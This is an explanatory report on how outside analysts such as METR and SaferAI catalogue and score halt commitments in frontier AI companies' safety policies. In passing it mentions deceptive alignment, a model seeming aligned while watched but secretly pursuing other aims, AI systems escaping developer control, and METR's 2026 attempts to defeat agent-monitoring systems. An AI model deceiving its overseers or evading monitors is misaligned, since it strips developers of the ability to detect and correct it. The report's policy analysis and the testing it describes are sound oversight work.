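# How outside analysts compare halt commitments in frontier AI safety policies

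## What is a halt commitment, and who compares them?

A halt commitment is an AI developer's statement that it will stop developing or deploying a model if stated conditions hold. Developers usually make it in a frontier safety policy, a published document on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control.

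METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by December 2025. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own a Frontier Safety Framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) treats them as one kind of document with two parts. In one part, the company describes the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue without further protection. In the other, it commits to adding that protection or, if the protection falls short, to stalling further training and release.

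### The if-then structure

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. A company names a capability threshold, meaning a described level of dangerous ability, and the security and anti-misuse safeguards that any model at that level must have. It promises to delay deployment, development or both until those safeguards are in place.

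A hypothetical chatbot company sets its threshold at a model that can talk a person with no laboratory training through making a known pathogen. Any such model must have a filter that hired attackers cannot get around in a month, and storage secure enough to stop a criminal gang from copying the model. The company tests a new model and finds that it is past the threshold, and the attackers get around the filter in two days. Under a halt commitment, the company must delay the release until the filter meets the requirement, and if the storage is not secure enough either, it must also stop training. Without a halt commitment, the company has made no promise about what it will do after the filter fails.

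According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers commonly evaluate what a model can do before they add safeguards, then analyse the risk that remains afterwards. Whether they halt depends on the later analysis, because they go ahead with a model that has dangerous capabilities if its safeguards work.

Neither test gives a definite answer. Nobody can run the real experiment, in which novices try to make and release a weapon with the model's help, so testers use easier tests, such as written questions on biology. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the harder ability, but one that passes may or may not have it. Some companies therefore leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near. Karnofsky thought a developer would probably have to pause at the warning signs, before any model crossed the threshold.

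He saw the format as a compromise between people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever come. The first group gets safeguards early, while the second has to accept little beyond the testing. He also acknowledged that voluntary promises are unlikely to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and that a careful company may lose ground to a careless one. He therefore suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause letting a company stop adhering if a rival that makes no such promise is close to building more capable models.

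A halt commitment is firm if the company says it will stop under stated conditions. It is conditional if an escape clause makes stopping depend on the company's discretion, on competitors or on undefined terms. It is absent if the policy never says the company will stop.

### Stopping development and stopping deployment

A development halt means stopping training or further capability work on a model. A deployment halt means withholding a model from release, or withdrawing it. METR lists the two separately and gives a different reason for each.

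Deployment is dangerous because, if many people have access to a model and its safeguards are weak, some of them will get around the safeguards and misuse the model. Keeping the model off the market addresses this risk.

A commitment to halt only deployment does not protect a model from theft. A trained model consists of its weights, a large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model and undo its training to refuse harmful requests. A company that keeps training a dangerous model without adequate security therefore risks having it stolen, even if the company never deploys it. METR also raises the problem of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while under observation but secretly pursues others. METR says developers can detect and correct such risks only during training.

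G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, follows this division closely in its policy. It must restrict deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary deployment safeguards, and pause further capability work if it cannot achieve the necessary security. OpenAI's first policy, as Karnofsky describes it, set two limits on a single risk scale. The company could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, but it could continue developing models that scored "high".

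A company may have reason to promise a deployment halt but not a development halt. If it worries mainly about what customers will do with a model, a deployment halt is enough. Amazon promises not to deploy a model past its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, and METR records no development halt for it. Companies probably also consider how much each halt would set them back. A deployment halt delays revenue, but research continues and staff can still use the withheld model in their own work, while a development halt gives competitors time to advance.

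The reverse case also exists. METR lists Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, under development halts only. Magic promised to stop further development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities were ready. That is a promise not to proceed blind, and it makes sense well before there is a product to withhold. (METR's overall count is close to even, with nine of twelve policies containing a deployment halt and eight a development halt.)

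A company's internal use of a model isn't clearly development or deployment, so two companies can both promise a "deployment halt" but stop different activities. G42 wrote its deployment safeguards for products it deploys externally. Google DeepMind also requires a review before large-scale internal deployment of models that could automate AI research.

### What the companies agreed at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, as the AI Seoul Summit opened, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has the same if-then structure. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable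 unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it will keep risks within them, and to continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below them. The halt commitment covers the extreme case. If a company has no mitigations that would bring the risks under its thresholds, it promises not to develop or deploy the model "at all".

The wording agreed at Seoul covers both halts, so a signatory's own policy falls short of that agreement if it promises only to withhold a model from release.

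The undertaking is also looser than the phrase "at all" suggests. The commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether its model has breached them. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they explain the change in public. But they accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, which gives outsiders something to hold them to. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher and Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

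Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. All were to publish a safety policy, the original sixteen by the Paris summit of February 2025. Three policies existed in August 2024. METR (2025) found twelve by March 2025, and there were still twelve in December. METR's index of the published documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also describes the status of the other eight signatories. 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no such policy. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on devices. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommended that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) publish a full safety policy.

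The policies also change over time. METR's index lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, and five date from February 2026 or later. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that v3.0, released that February, weakened the company's pause commitment. Anthropic also maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in such documents, reproduces a changelog for it with three revisions between March and July 2026. Any verdict on "Anthropic's halt commitment" therefore needs a date and a version number; METR's December 2025 count, for example, is based on v2.2.

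### Catalogues, trackers and scorecards

Outside groups compare the policies in three ways. A catalogue records whether each policy contains a given element, without grading it. A commitment tracker keeps a running record of what companies promised and whether they did it. A scorecard grades the policies against criteria.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the most important catalogue for halt commitments. METR first published it in August 2024 and has updated it several times, most recently in December 2025. It groups excerpts from each policy under headings that include the two kinds of halt. METR says that listing a document in its index does not mean it endorses the document's substance.

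The main tracker is the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which the watchdog group The Midas Project released in February 2025, just after the deadline. The group concluded that most signatories had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, also keeps a list of company commitments. He explains in *AI companies' commitments* that the list is not connected to his scorecard on the same site.

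That scorecard, which Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, rates what leading developers do to avert catastrophic risks. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, focuses on the policies themselves. Its fullest published study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scores twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34%. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index that month. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including their safety policies.

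These scorecards are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety policies from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel decides the grades. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. If SaferAI and the institute's index agree about a company, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent assessments.

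Two kinds of comparison can give different results without either being wrong about the text. Suppose the invented chatbot company had written only that it "may pause development where appropriate". A catalogue could list a halt condition as present, while a scorecard could give the same sentence very few marks.

### Who uses the results

Stelling and colleagues name four audiences. Regulators can check whether a policy meets legal requirements, and investors can judge their exposure to AI risks. Businesses that build products on a model can see what liabilities they might inherit, and civil society groups can use the findings in campaigns. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also cites one such comparison, the Seoul Commitment Tracker. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities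 grow* (2026) publicized the Future of Life Institute's finding that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pause commitments.

Companies also pay some attention. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey of developers was already affecting their internal discussions, though he is not a neutral source. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their weights openly and leave safety controls to the customer. Axios noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern.

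All these readers can compare a written halt clause with what the company later does, which is its advantage over an executive's assurance in an interview. Such clauses have also had some legal weight since 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a policy of this kind. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the law also prohibits these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further on halting because its signatories agree to proceed with development, sale or use only if they determine that the systemic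 risks are acceptable.

The wording of halt commitments may also shape later laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills through June 2026 and finds that the more modest ones, which mirror existing industry practice, became law while the strictest failed. If that pattern holds, legislators are more likely to adopt a halt requirement that companies have already written into their own policies.

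California law holds a company to its own safety policy, so a firm halt clause exposes the company to more legal risk than a vague one. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". The strength of that reason depends on enforcement. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation of a developer's own policy, and note that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

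## How does METR decide that a policy contains a halt condition?

METR's catalogue counts a vague halt condition the same as a strict one, even if the policy says the company "may" halt rather than that it "will."

### Definitions, excerpts and a table

METR based its checklist on the themes shared by the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, which it compared in August 2024. By March 2025 it had arranged those themes as nine elements, from capability thresholds to plans for updating the policy, and that month it checked nine newer policies against them.

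For each element, METR writes a one-sentence definition and a paragraph on why the element matters. It then quotes, company by company, the passages it considers to meet the definition. A summary table lists the companies that have such a passage.

Two of the elements concern halting. METR defines one as commitments to stop deploying models and the other as commitments to halt model development, in both cases if "capabilities of concern emerge before the adequate mitigations can be put in place". Taken literally, these definitions require a passage to contain a commitment, an act of stopping and a trigger, which is a dangerous capability arriving before its safeguards. METR adds that safeguards may be too weak for the model's abilities, so that determined attackers get around them, or the kind of safeguard that a new risk calls for may be missing.

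According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts for dangerous abilities, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold. It is harder to settle whether the safeguards are "adequate", and the definition leaves that judgment to each company. METR said in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

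In December 2025, METR listed nine of the twelve policies for halting deployment and eight for halting development:

| METR lists the policy for | Companies |
|---|---|
| Halting deployment and halting development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Halting deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Halting development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

By METR's count, eleven of the twelve companies have some kind of halt condition, but only six have conditions for halting both development and deployment. So six of the twenty Seoul signatories have put both halves of the Seoul commitment to halt into their own policies.

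Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, is missing from both lists, probably because its policy doesn't describe a catastrophic ability that could trigger a halt. METR notes that Cohere concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegally discriminatory outputs. Its safeguards are blocklists, automated filters and human review.

METR can count a policy as having a halt condition even if the company doesn't say which capability would trigger the halt. In its March 2025 table, METR found no capability thresholds in the policy of Naver, a South Korean internet company, but still listed it as having a condition for halting deployment. It found none in NVIDIA's policy either, and in December it listed NVIDIA as having a condition for halting development because of a phrase about pausing "when necessary".

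### How little wording is enough

METR includes OpenAI on the deployment list based on two excerpts. In the first, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend better safeguards or different terms of deployment if it finds that a model's safeguards do not sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The second gives all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates.

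The two passages METR quotes describe who decides, but OpenAI does not promise in either one to withhold a model. If the panel found the safeguards on a new model too weak and recommended stronger ones, the CEO could release the model anyway without violating either passage. The passages therefore lack the commitment to stop that the definition requires.

METR quotes a firmer sentence from the same policy, beginning "We do not deploy", but places it under capability thresholds. OpenAI therefore probably belongs on the list, and METR chose a poor excerpt to support its inclusion.

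Its entry for halting development is much clearer. It quotes OpenAI's guidelines for models at the "critical" level, under which the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the critical standard. But on the wording of that line alone, OpenAI may resume once it has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't yet put them in place.

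Naver's entry depends on the word "should". The company writes that it "should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective", which could be a rule or an aspiration. (Naver is a Korean company, so the verb may partly reflect translation.) It then says that "in theory" there may be cases where AI systems are used for special purposes and need safety guardrails, and that in those cases they should not be deployed. It is hard to tell which systems Naver has in mind, or whether it expects to encounter any. METR also quotes this passage under deployment safeguards, so it lists Naver under two elements based on the same few sentences.

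Amazon is on the same list, and its entry in METR's table is identical to Naver's, but its clause is far more definite. If tests show that a model meets a capability threshold and Amazon's measures cannot appropriately mitigate the risks, Amazon "will not deploy the model" until it has found and applied additional safeguards. This clause meets the full definition because it commits Amazon to stop and states what triggers the stop.

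Magic's promise to stop if its tests for dangerous capabilities are not ready in time doesn't really match the definition of a development halt. The trigger is a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, which a model could reach without having any dangerous ability. Magic can start again when the tests are ready, even without new safeguards. METR also quotes a passage that fits better. If a risk passes a "red-line", Magic will adopt safety measures that "include delaying or pausing development in the worst case" until it has mitigated or contained the capability. But "include" and "in the worst case" leave Magic free to choose some other measure first.

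The catalogue can also miss a commitment. METR leaves Magic off the deployment list, though elsewhere it quotes two passages from Magic that come close to a deployment halt. Under deployment safeguards, Magic says that mitigations "will be required" before wide release if its dangerous-capability tests trigger. Under the timing of tests, it promises to test any model beyond the current frontier of coding performance for dangerous capabilities, and to ensure sufficient protective measures, before deploying it publicly. In a footnote to its first edition, METR described Magic's policy as including a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models without such tests and mitigations. Magic's commitment is at least as close to the definition as Naver's "should".

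The halting sections also contain only part of the relevant text for Meta's policy. METR lists Meta for both halts and quotes its commitments not to release a model at its high risk threshold and to stop development at its critical one. The details of the development halt appear under deployment safeguards. If a model seems to enable one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, Meta pauses development and investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds such barriers, it adds the new scenario to its policy and reassesses the model, which may then move to a lower risk category. The pause can therefore end because Meta reclassified the model, without any change to safeguards.

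An entry in the table means that METR found a passage about halting that it was willing to quote, but the passage may not contain a promise. A company with no entry may still have made one elsewhere in the excerpts, so it makes sense to read the rest before concluding that the company has promised nothing.

### Anthropic's clause on pausing training

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contains the most detailed halt clause that METR quotes. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the clause concerns the third level, ASL-3. Its deployment standard requires protection against persistent attempts at misuse, and its security standard requires protection against theft of the model's weights by most attackers. These include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees.

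The procedure begins when Anthropic determines that a model requires ASL-3 safeguards and finds it cannot put them in place immediately. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, may approve interim measures that are faster or simpler but provide the same level of assurance. These measures might include blocking some of the model's responses or storing the weights on an isolated network.

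If interim measures cannot adequately reduce the risk, Anthropic must withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. If the problem is security, it must delete the weights.

Anthropic must also compare each model it is still training with the model that requires the ASL-3 security standard. If the new model is at least as capable, Anthropic writes, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Before resuming, it must also establish that the standard is sufficient for that model.

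Anthropic makes a firm commitment. It names the condition, says it will stop, and makes restarting depend on safeguards that exist and work. Magic, by contrast, can restart when it has finished its tests.

Anthropic's policy still leaves a good deal to the company's judgement. Anthropic decides whether a model requires ASL-3 safeguards, whether an interim measure is as good as the required safeguards, and whether a partly trained model is "comparable" to a finished one. In the version that METR quoted in November 2024, Anthropic also wrote that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary", given the interim protections available.

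This procedure gives Anthropic the same two entries in the table as OpenAI. The table is out of date, because Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its policy.

### Four editions of the catalogue

METR has published the catalogue four times and changed its definition of halting once.

| Edition | Policies | Halting deployment | Halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 3 | 3 (combined heading) | 3 (combined heading) |
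| November 2024 | 3 | 3 (combined heading) | 3 (combined heading) |
| March 2025 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| December 2025 | 12 | 9 | 8 |

The first edition put deployment halts and development halts under a single heading. It covered commitments to stop deploying models "and, if necessary, halt development" if the dangerous abilities came before improved safeguards. A development halt was thus a further step after a deployment halt, and METR included it because of the risk of theft.

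Anthropic's excerpt in that edition came from its original policy, in which the company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level. Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training.

The November 2024 edition kept the definition and the other two companies' halt excerpts. METR replaced Anthropic's excerpt because the company had issued a new policy in October, which set out a procedure of interim measures, stronger restrictions and training pauses. The older excerpt was a general promise about every safety level, which is easier to reinterpret, while the new procedure covers ASL-3 but not ASL-4, so it is debatable which binds Anthropic more tightly. METR's table doesn't distinguish between them, because either text counts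 as a halt condition.

In March 2025, METR split the heading in two, separating halts to deployment from halts to development. Most of the lists' value comes from this split. Under the old heading, it would have been unclear how to classify Amazon, which promises only to withhold a model, or Magic, whose listed clauses concern only development. METR also added deceptive alignment as a second reason to halt development. The trigger stayed almost the same, but METR changed "improved" safeguards to "adequate" ones.

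In December 2025, METR kept both definitions and added one company to each list, xAI for deployment and NVIDIA for development. xAI's policy had been a draft in March, with placeholder figures for its thresholds. NVIDIA's document has the same title in both editions, so METR may have found a sentence it had overlooked. Neither company was on the other list, so the number of companies on both lists stayed at six.

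The rising counts suggest that halt commitments became slightly more common during 2025. The excerpts give a less encouraging picture. In March, METR quoted OpenAI's original rule against deploying a model above "medium" risk. By December, OpenAI had a new policy, and METR filled the same slot with the advisory panel's power to recommend and the leadership's power to decide. OpenAI stayed on the list. (Its leadership had the last word under the old policy too, but METR's excerpt then contained a rule for it to apply.)

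METR derived the elements of its checklist from what the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies had in common, so those three companies were listed under every element from the start, and they were still listed under all nine in March 2025. A company drops off a list only if it removes the subject from its policy altogether or METR stops counting what remains, so changing "we will not" to "we may" doesn't affect the count.

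METR had not published a fifth edition by late November 2026, and its list of updates shows the edition of 9 December 2025 as the latest. During 2026, METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and tried to defeat the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. That work probably reveals more about the companies' safety than another count of clauses would, but it leaves the main catalogue of halt commitments nearly a year old, and the catalogue does not cover the policies that companies have rewritten since.

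### Other catalogues

The UK government included pausing in a list of safety practices before METR did. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from October 2023, set out nine practices for AI companies' policies. The first was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are not in place. A company can be prepared to pause without committing to do so. METR's definition is stricter because it requires a commitment, though the excerpts METR chooses do not always meet that standard.

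The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* next, in November 2024. The brief records what the Forum's member companies agreed a policy should contain. It lists five components and places halting under risk mitigation. According to a table in the brief, companies should state a commitment to pause development or public deployment if the risks remain too high after mitigation.

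The main text of the brief uses weaker wording. If a model passes a threshold and they have no effective safeguards, companies "commit to taking appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment". Restriction is only an example, so a company could argue that some other action was appropriate.

The Frontier Model Forum says this commitment is "present in all existing safety frameworks". Four months later, METR found a deployment halt in eight of twelve policies and a development halt in seven. These findings seem to contradict each other mostly because of differences in timing and definition.

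According to the Forum, only a handful of companies had published policies in November 2024, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Magic. The Forum also asks for a commitment to pause either development or deployment. If METR's December 2025 lists were combined so that either commitment counted, eleven of the twelve policies would pass, all except Cohere's.

The Forum's claim is weak evidence because it is hardly independent. Its members were describing their own documents, and the brief refers readers to METR's catalogue for examples. The claim does show that in late 2024 the leading developers accepted a pause commitment as a normal part of a policy and as a requirement of the Seoul agreement. A company that later weakened its halt clause was therefore moving away from a standard that its own industry group had published.

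*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) combines the views of companies, governments and researchers on how to write an effective policy. It groups emerging practices into three areas, which are risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. It has no separate area for halting, whereas two of METR's nine elements cover it.

A halt commitment could reasonably belong to either of the last two areas. Withholding a model reduces risk as a safeguard does, but it also raises the question of who in the company has the authority to decide. OpenAI's deployment excerpts are entirely about authority, which may be why they look so odd under METR's heading. The division that Buhl and colleagues use is probably more helpful for drafting a policy, because it prompts the author to settle who can order a halt, while METR's lists show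 more directly which companies have promised one.

For each policy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates the risks covered, the levels of risk or capability, and the company's planned responses at some of those levels. Its entry for Microsoft's high and critical levels is "further review and mitigations required". METR quotes a promise to pause from the same company's policy and lists Microsoft for both halts. The two are compatible, since the review comes first and the pause applies if mitigation fails. But a reader who saw only the newer table could easily conclude that Microsoft had made no halt commitment.

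### What a presence table is good for

METR says it does not endorse the policies it indexes, and hopes that making them accessible will allow more dialogue, comparison and critique. It also offers to help AI developers that are considering a policy, and has written example drafts for them. Because METR advises the companies whose policies it catalogues, it probably has some reason to list their clauses and leave the grading to others.

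The excerpts are the most useful part because METR gives the exact words and usually the page number, so anyone can check an entry in a few minutes and disagree with it. Most of the criticisms above rest on text that METR printed. The older editions are still available, so readers can also compare OpenAI's March 2025 clause with the December one and see the change that the table doesn't show.

The table works well for comparing one element with another. In March 2025, METR found deployment safeguards in eleven of the twelve policies but a deployment halt in only eight. Magic, xAI and NVIDIA described safeguards without, in METR's reading, saying that they would hold back a model if the safeguards failed. The gap was wider on security, where eleven companies described how they would protect their models' weights but only seven had a condition for halting development. Halting development and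 methods for drawing out a model's full abilities were the elements that the fewest companies included.

Companies are evidently more willing to say what protection they will build than what they will give up if that protection fails. This finding holds despite the low bar for counting a halt clause, because fewer clauses would pass a stricter test, and the gap would widen unless the test also excluded some of the safeguards.

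Readers can make a similar comparison for the law using the December edition, where METR prints relevant legal passages beneath each element. METR quotes the European Code of Practice's rule on acceptable risk under both kinds of halt. That rule also requires signatories to act before proceeding if the risks will foreseeably become unacceptable.

METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53 under deployment but not under halting development. The quoted passage requires large developers to describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it does not require a halt. The law also requires companies to comply with their own policies, so a development halt is probably enforceable in California only against a company whose policy includes one.

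## How does SaferAI score a policy for halting development?

SaferAI gives each frontier safety policy a mark out of 100% for its commitment to halt, whereas METR only lists such commitments. SaferAI takes marks off if the wording leaves the company free to continue development. In the latest version of its fullest study, no company gets more than 50%.

### How SaferAI arrives at a mark

Stelling and colleagues published the study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They marked twelve policies on 65 criteria each, for a total of 780 marks. For each mark, they give the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can check the mark against the text.

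The criteria come from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, SaferAI's chief executive, and several colleagues published earlier in 2025. Under the framework, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and shows that it stays below that level. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and think low scores may be natural in such a young field. Campos and two of his co-authors on the framework also worked on the study, so SaferAI is scoring the companies against a standard it wrote.

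SaferAI groups its criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. It scores halting under risk analysis and evaluation.

SaferAI uses seven marks. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention a subject and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. It gets 25% for sparse and underdeveloped detail, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for a thorough one with minor gaps. Excellent treatment gets 90% and exemplary treatment gets 100%. There are no marks between 25% and 50% or between 50% and 75%, so two halt clauses of noticeably different strength can easily get the same mark.

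One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions, including the one that covers halting, and another scored governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. The team revised the scores until little disagreement remained, so each published score is an agreed one rather than an average of independent judgments.

A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". Stelling and colleagues think a policy should let outsiders know in advance how a company will respond to a danger, and discretionary wording makes that harder. They accept that outside auditors can also hold a company to account by checking what it does, and they give credit for such auditing on some criteria.

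### The checklist for halting

SaferAI scores halting under criterion 2.2.4, which concerns pausing development when a company misses a required "KCI threshold". A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a company's safeguards work, while a key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, usually by what it can do. SaferAI wants companies to set thresholds for both and pair them in the usual if-then form. Criterion 2.2.4 covers what a company does if its safeguards fall short of the required threshold.

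The appendix to the study has a checklist for the criterion, with three entries:

- For any pair of thresholds, if the company cannot show that its safeguards meet the required standard, it commits to pausing development and/or deployment until they do.
- The company describes a process, or a credible plan for one, for pausing development before the risk becomes unacceptable.
- The company describes a process for withdrawing a model that it has already deployed.

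Suppose the invented chatbot company promises to hold back its model until the filter can withstand hired attackers for a month. This commits the company to pause until its safeguards work. But a half-trained model might already be able to coach a novice through making a pathogen, so the company must also explain how it would stop training before that point. Attackers might also find a way around the filter six months after release, so for full marks, the policy must explain how the company would take the model down.

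SaferAI's checklist also requires a company to pause if it cannot show that its safeguards are good enough, including when tests are inconclusive. METR's definition does not require this. Tests of dangerous capabilities rarely give a definite answer, so this difference could greatly affect how often a company has to pause.

Stelling and colleagues don't seem to have treated a promise to halt only development or only deployment as enough, although the words "and/or" suggest that it is. Amazon firmly promises to halt deployment and gets 25%. They object that Amazon doesn't commit to halting development. They also find it unclear whether "deployment" includes use inside the company, because some of Amazon's sentences mention only public deployment. Magic, which METR lists only for halting development, also gets 25%, though its wording is looser than Amazon's.

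A company that promises only one of the two kinds of halt in the Seoul commitment therefore seems to earn about a quarter of the marks. That standard is defensible because the signatories promised both, but the checklist should have stated it. The treatment of discretion is harder to defend. xAI gets 50% although it writes only that it "may" shut a system down, while Amazon gets 25% for "will not".

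### What a halt commitment adds to the overall score

Criterion 2.2.4 counts for 20% of a group of criteria on putting a company's risk tolerance into practice. The group counts for 65% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is 25% of the overall score:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325

Halting is therefore worth 3.25% of the total, so a policy could in principle score almost 97% without any commitment to halt.

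This is about twice the average weight of the 65 criteria, which is about 1.5%. Some criteria count for more, such as covering the main risks named in the research literature (5%) and explaining why the policy leaves any of them out (also 5%).

The overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scores 50% for halting and Cohere 0%, but this difference accounts for only 1.6 of the 26 points between their overall scores. Governance, which includes risk officers, outside audits and whistleblower protection, accounts for more than ten points. Anthropic scores 49% on governance and Cohere 7%.

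If Anthropic had deleted its halt commitment and changed nothing else, its overall score would have fallen to about 32%, still the second highest of the twelve. Anthropic could then have more than made up the loss by giving better reasons for the risks it leaves out. It has 25% on that criterion, and a rise to 75% would be worth 2.5 points. (The deletion might cost it a little elsewhere, because SaferAI also gives credit for Anthropic's incident procedures, which include pausing training.)

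SaferAI may still consider halting important. In the abstract of the first version, Stelling and colleagues named thresholds for pausing development among the most critical gaps in the policies, though the revised abstract refers more generally to vague commitments. Spreading the weight across several criteria also makes sense, because a promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate has little force if the company never describes a dangerous capability or an adequate safeguard. The criteria on those descriptions, and on whether the two match, are together worth 13% of the total.

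The overall score gives halting a low weight, which makes sense in a measure of risk management as a whole but makes the score a poor guide to whether a company has promised to stop. For example, G42 ranks above Meta overall despite receiving half of Meta's mark for halting. The score for risk analysis and evaluation is somewhat more informative, since halting makes up 13% of it. A perfect halt commitment would raise Cohere's score in that dimension from 5% to 18%, just above the median of 17%. Readers interested specifically in halting will learn more from the mark for criterion 2.2.4 and the reasons for it.

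### Why Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta get 50%

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all get 50% for halting, with different strengths and weaknesses.

Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy. Stelling and colleagues credit it for committing to pause the training of more capable models and for mentioning withdrawal of a deployed model as a last resort. Their main objection is that Anthropic does not define in advance the interim measures it would take before either step. If the required safeguards are not ready, it promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which they think leaves its executives too much discretion. They want Anthropic to name the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable and development stops, and to set out the conditions and process for withdrawing a model.

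The objection about interim measures is strong, because a company that can always approve a substitute for the missing safeguards may never have to stop. The complaint about withdrawal seems less fair. Anthropic does give a condition for withdrawal, the failure of interim measures, though it doesn't say how quickly it must happen.

SaferAI raises another problem under a different criterion, and it probably matters more. Anthropic had not yet defined its safeguards for ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. SaferAI's checklist requires a halt for any pair of thresholds, but without those safeguards the ASL-4 pair was incomplete.

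SaferAI finds OpenAI's commitment to halt development at its "critical" capability level clear enough, but objects that OpenAI only has to specify safeguards before resuming, not prove that they are sufficient. The halt also depends on OpenAI detecting that a model has passed the critical threshold, and the model may be dangerous in the meantime. SaferAI wants a credible plan for pausing before critical capabilities appear. It also notes that OpenAI does not address withdrawing a model after release.

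OpenAI's own text partly answers the criticism about timing. In a passage quoted in that criticism, OpenAI calls for additional safeguards during the development of models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the critical level. A forecast would let the company act early. But OpenAI uses the word "halt" only for the critical thresholds, and for a model approaching one it promises extra safeguards and "extreme caution". The criticism is therefore correct that OpenAI has no firm commitment to stop before a model reaches a critical threshold.

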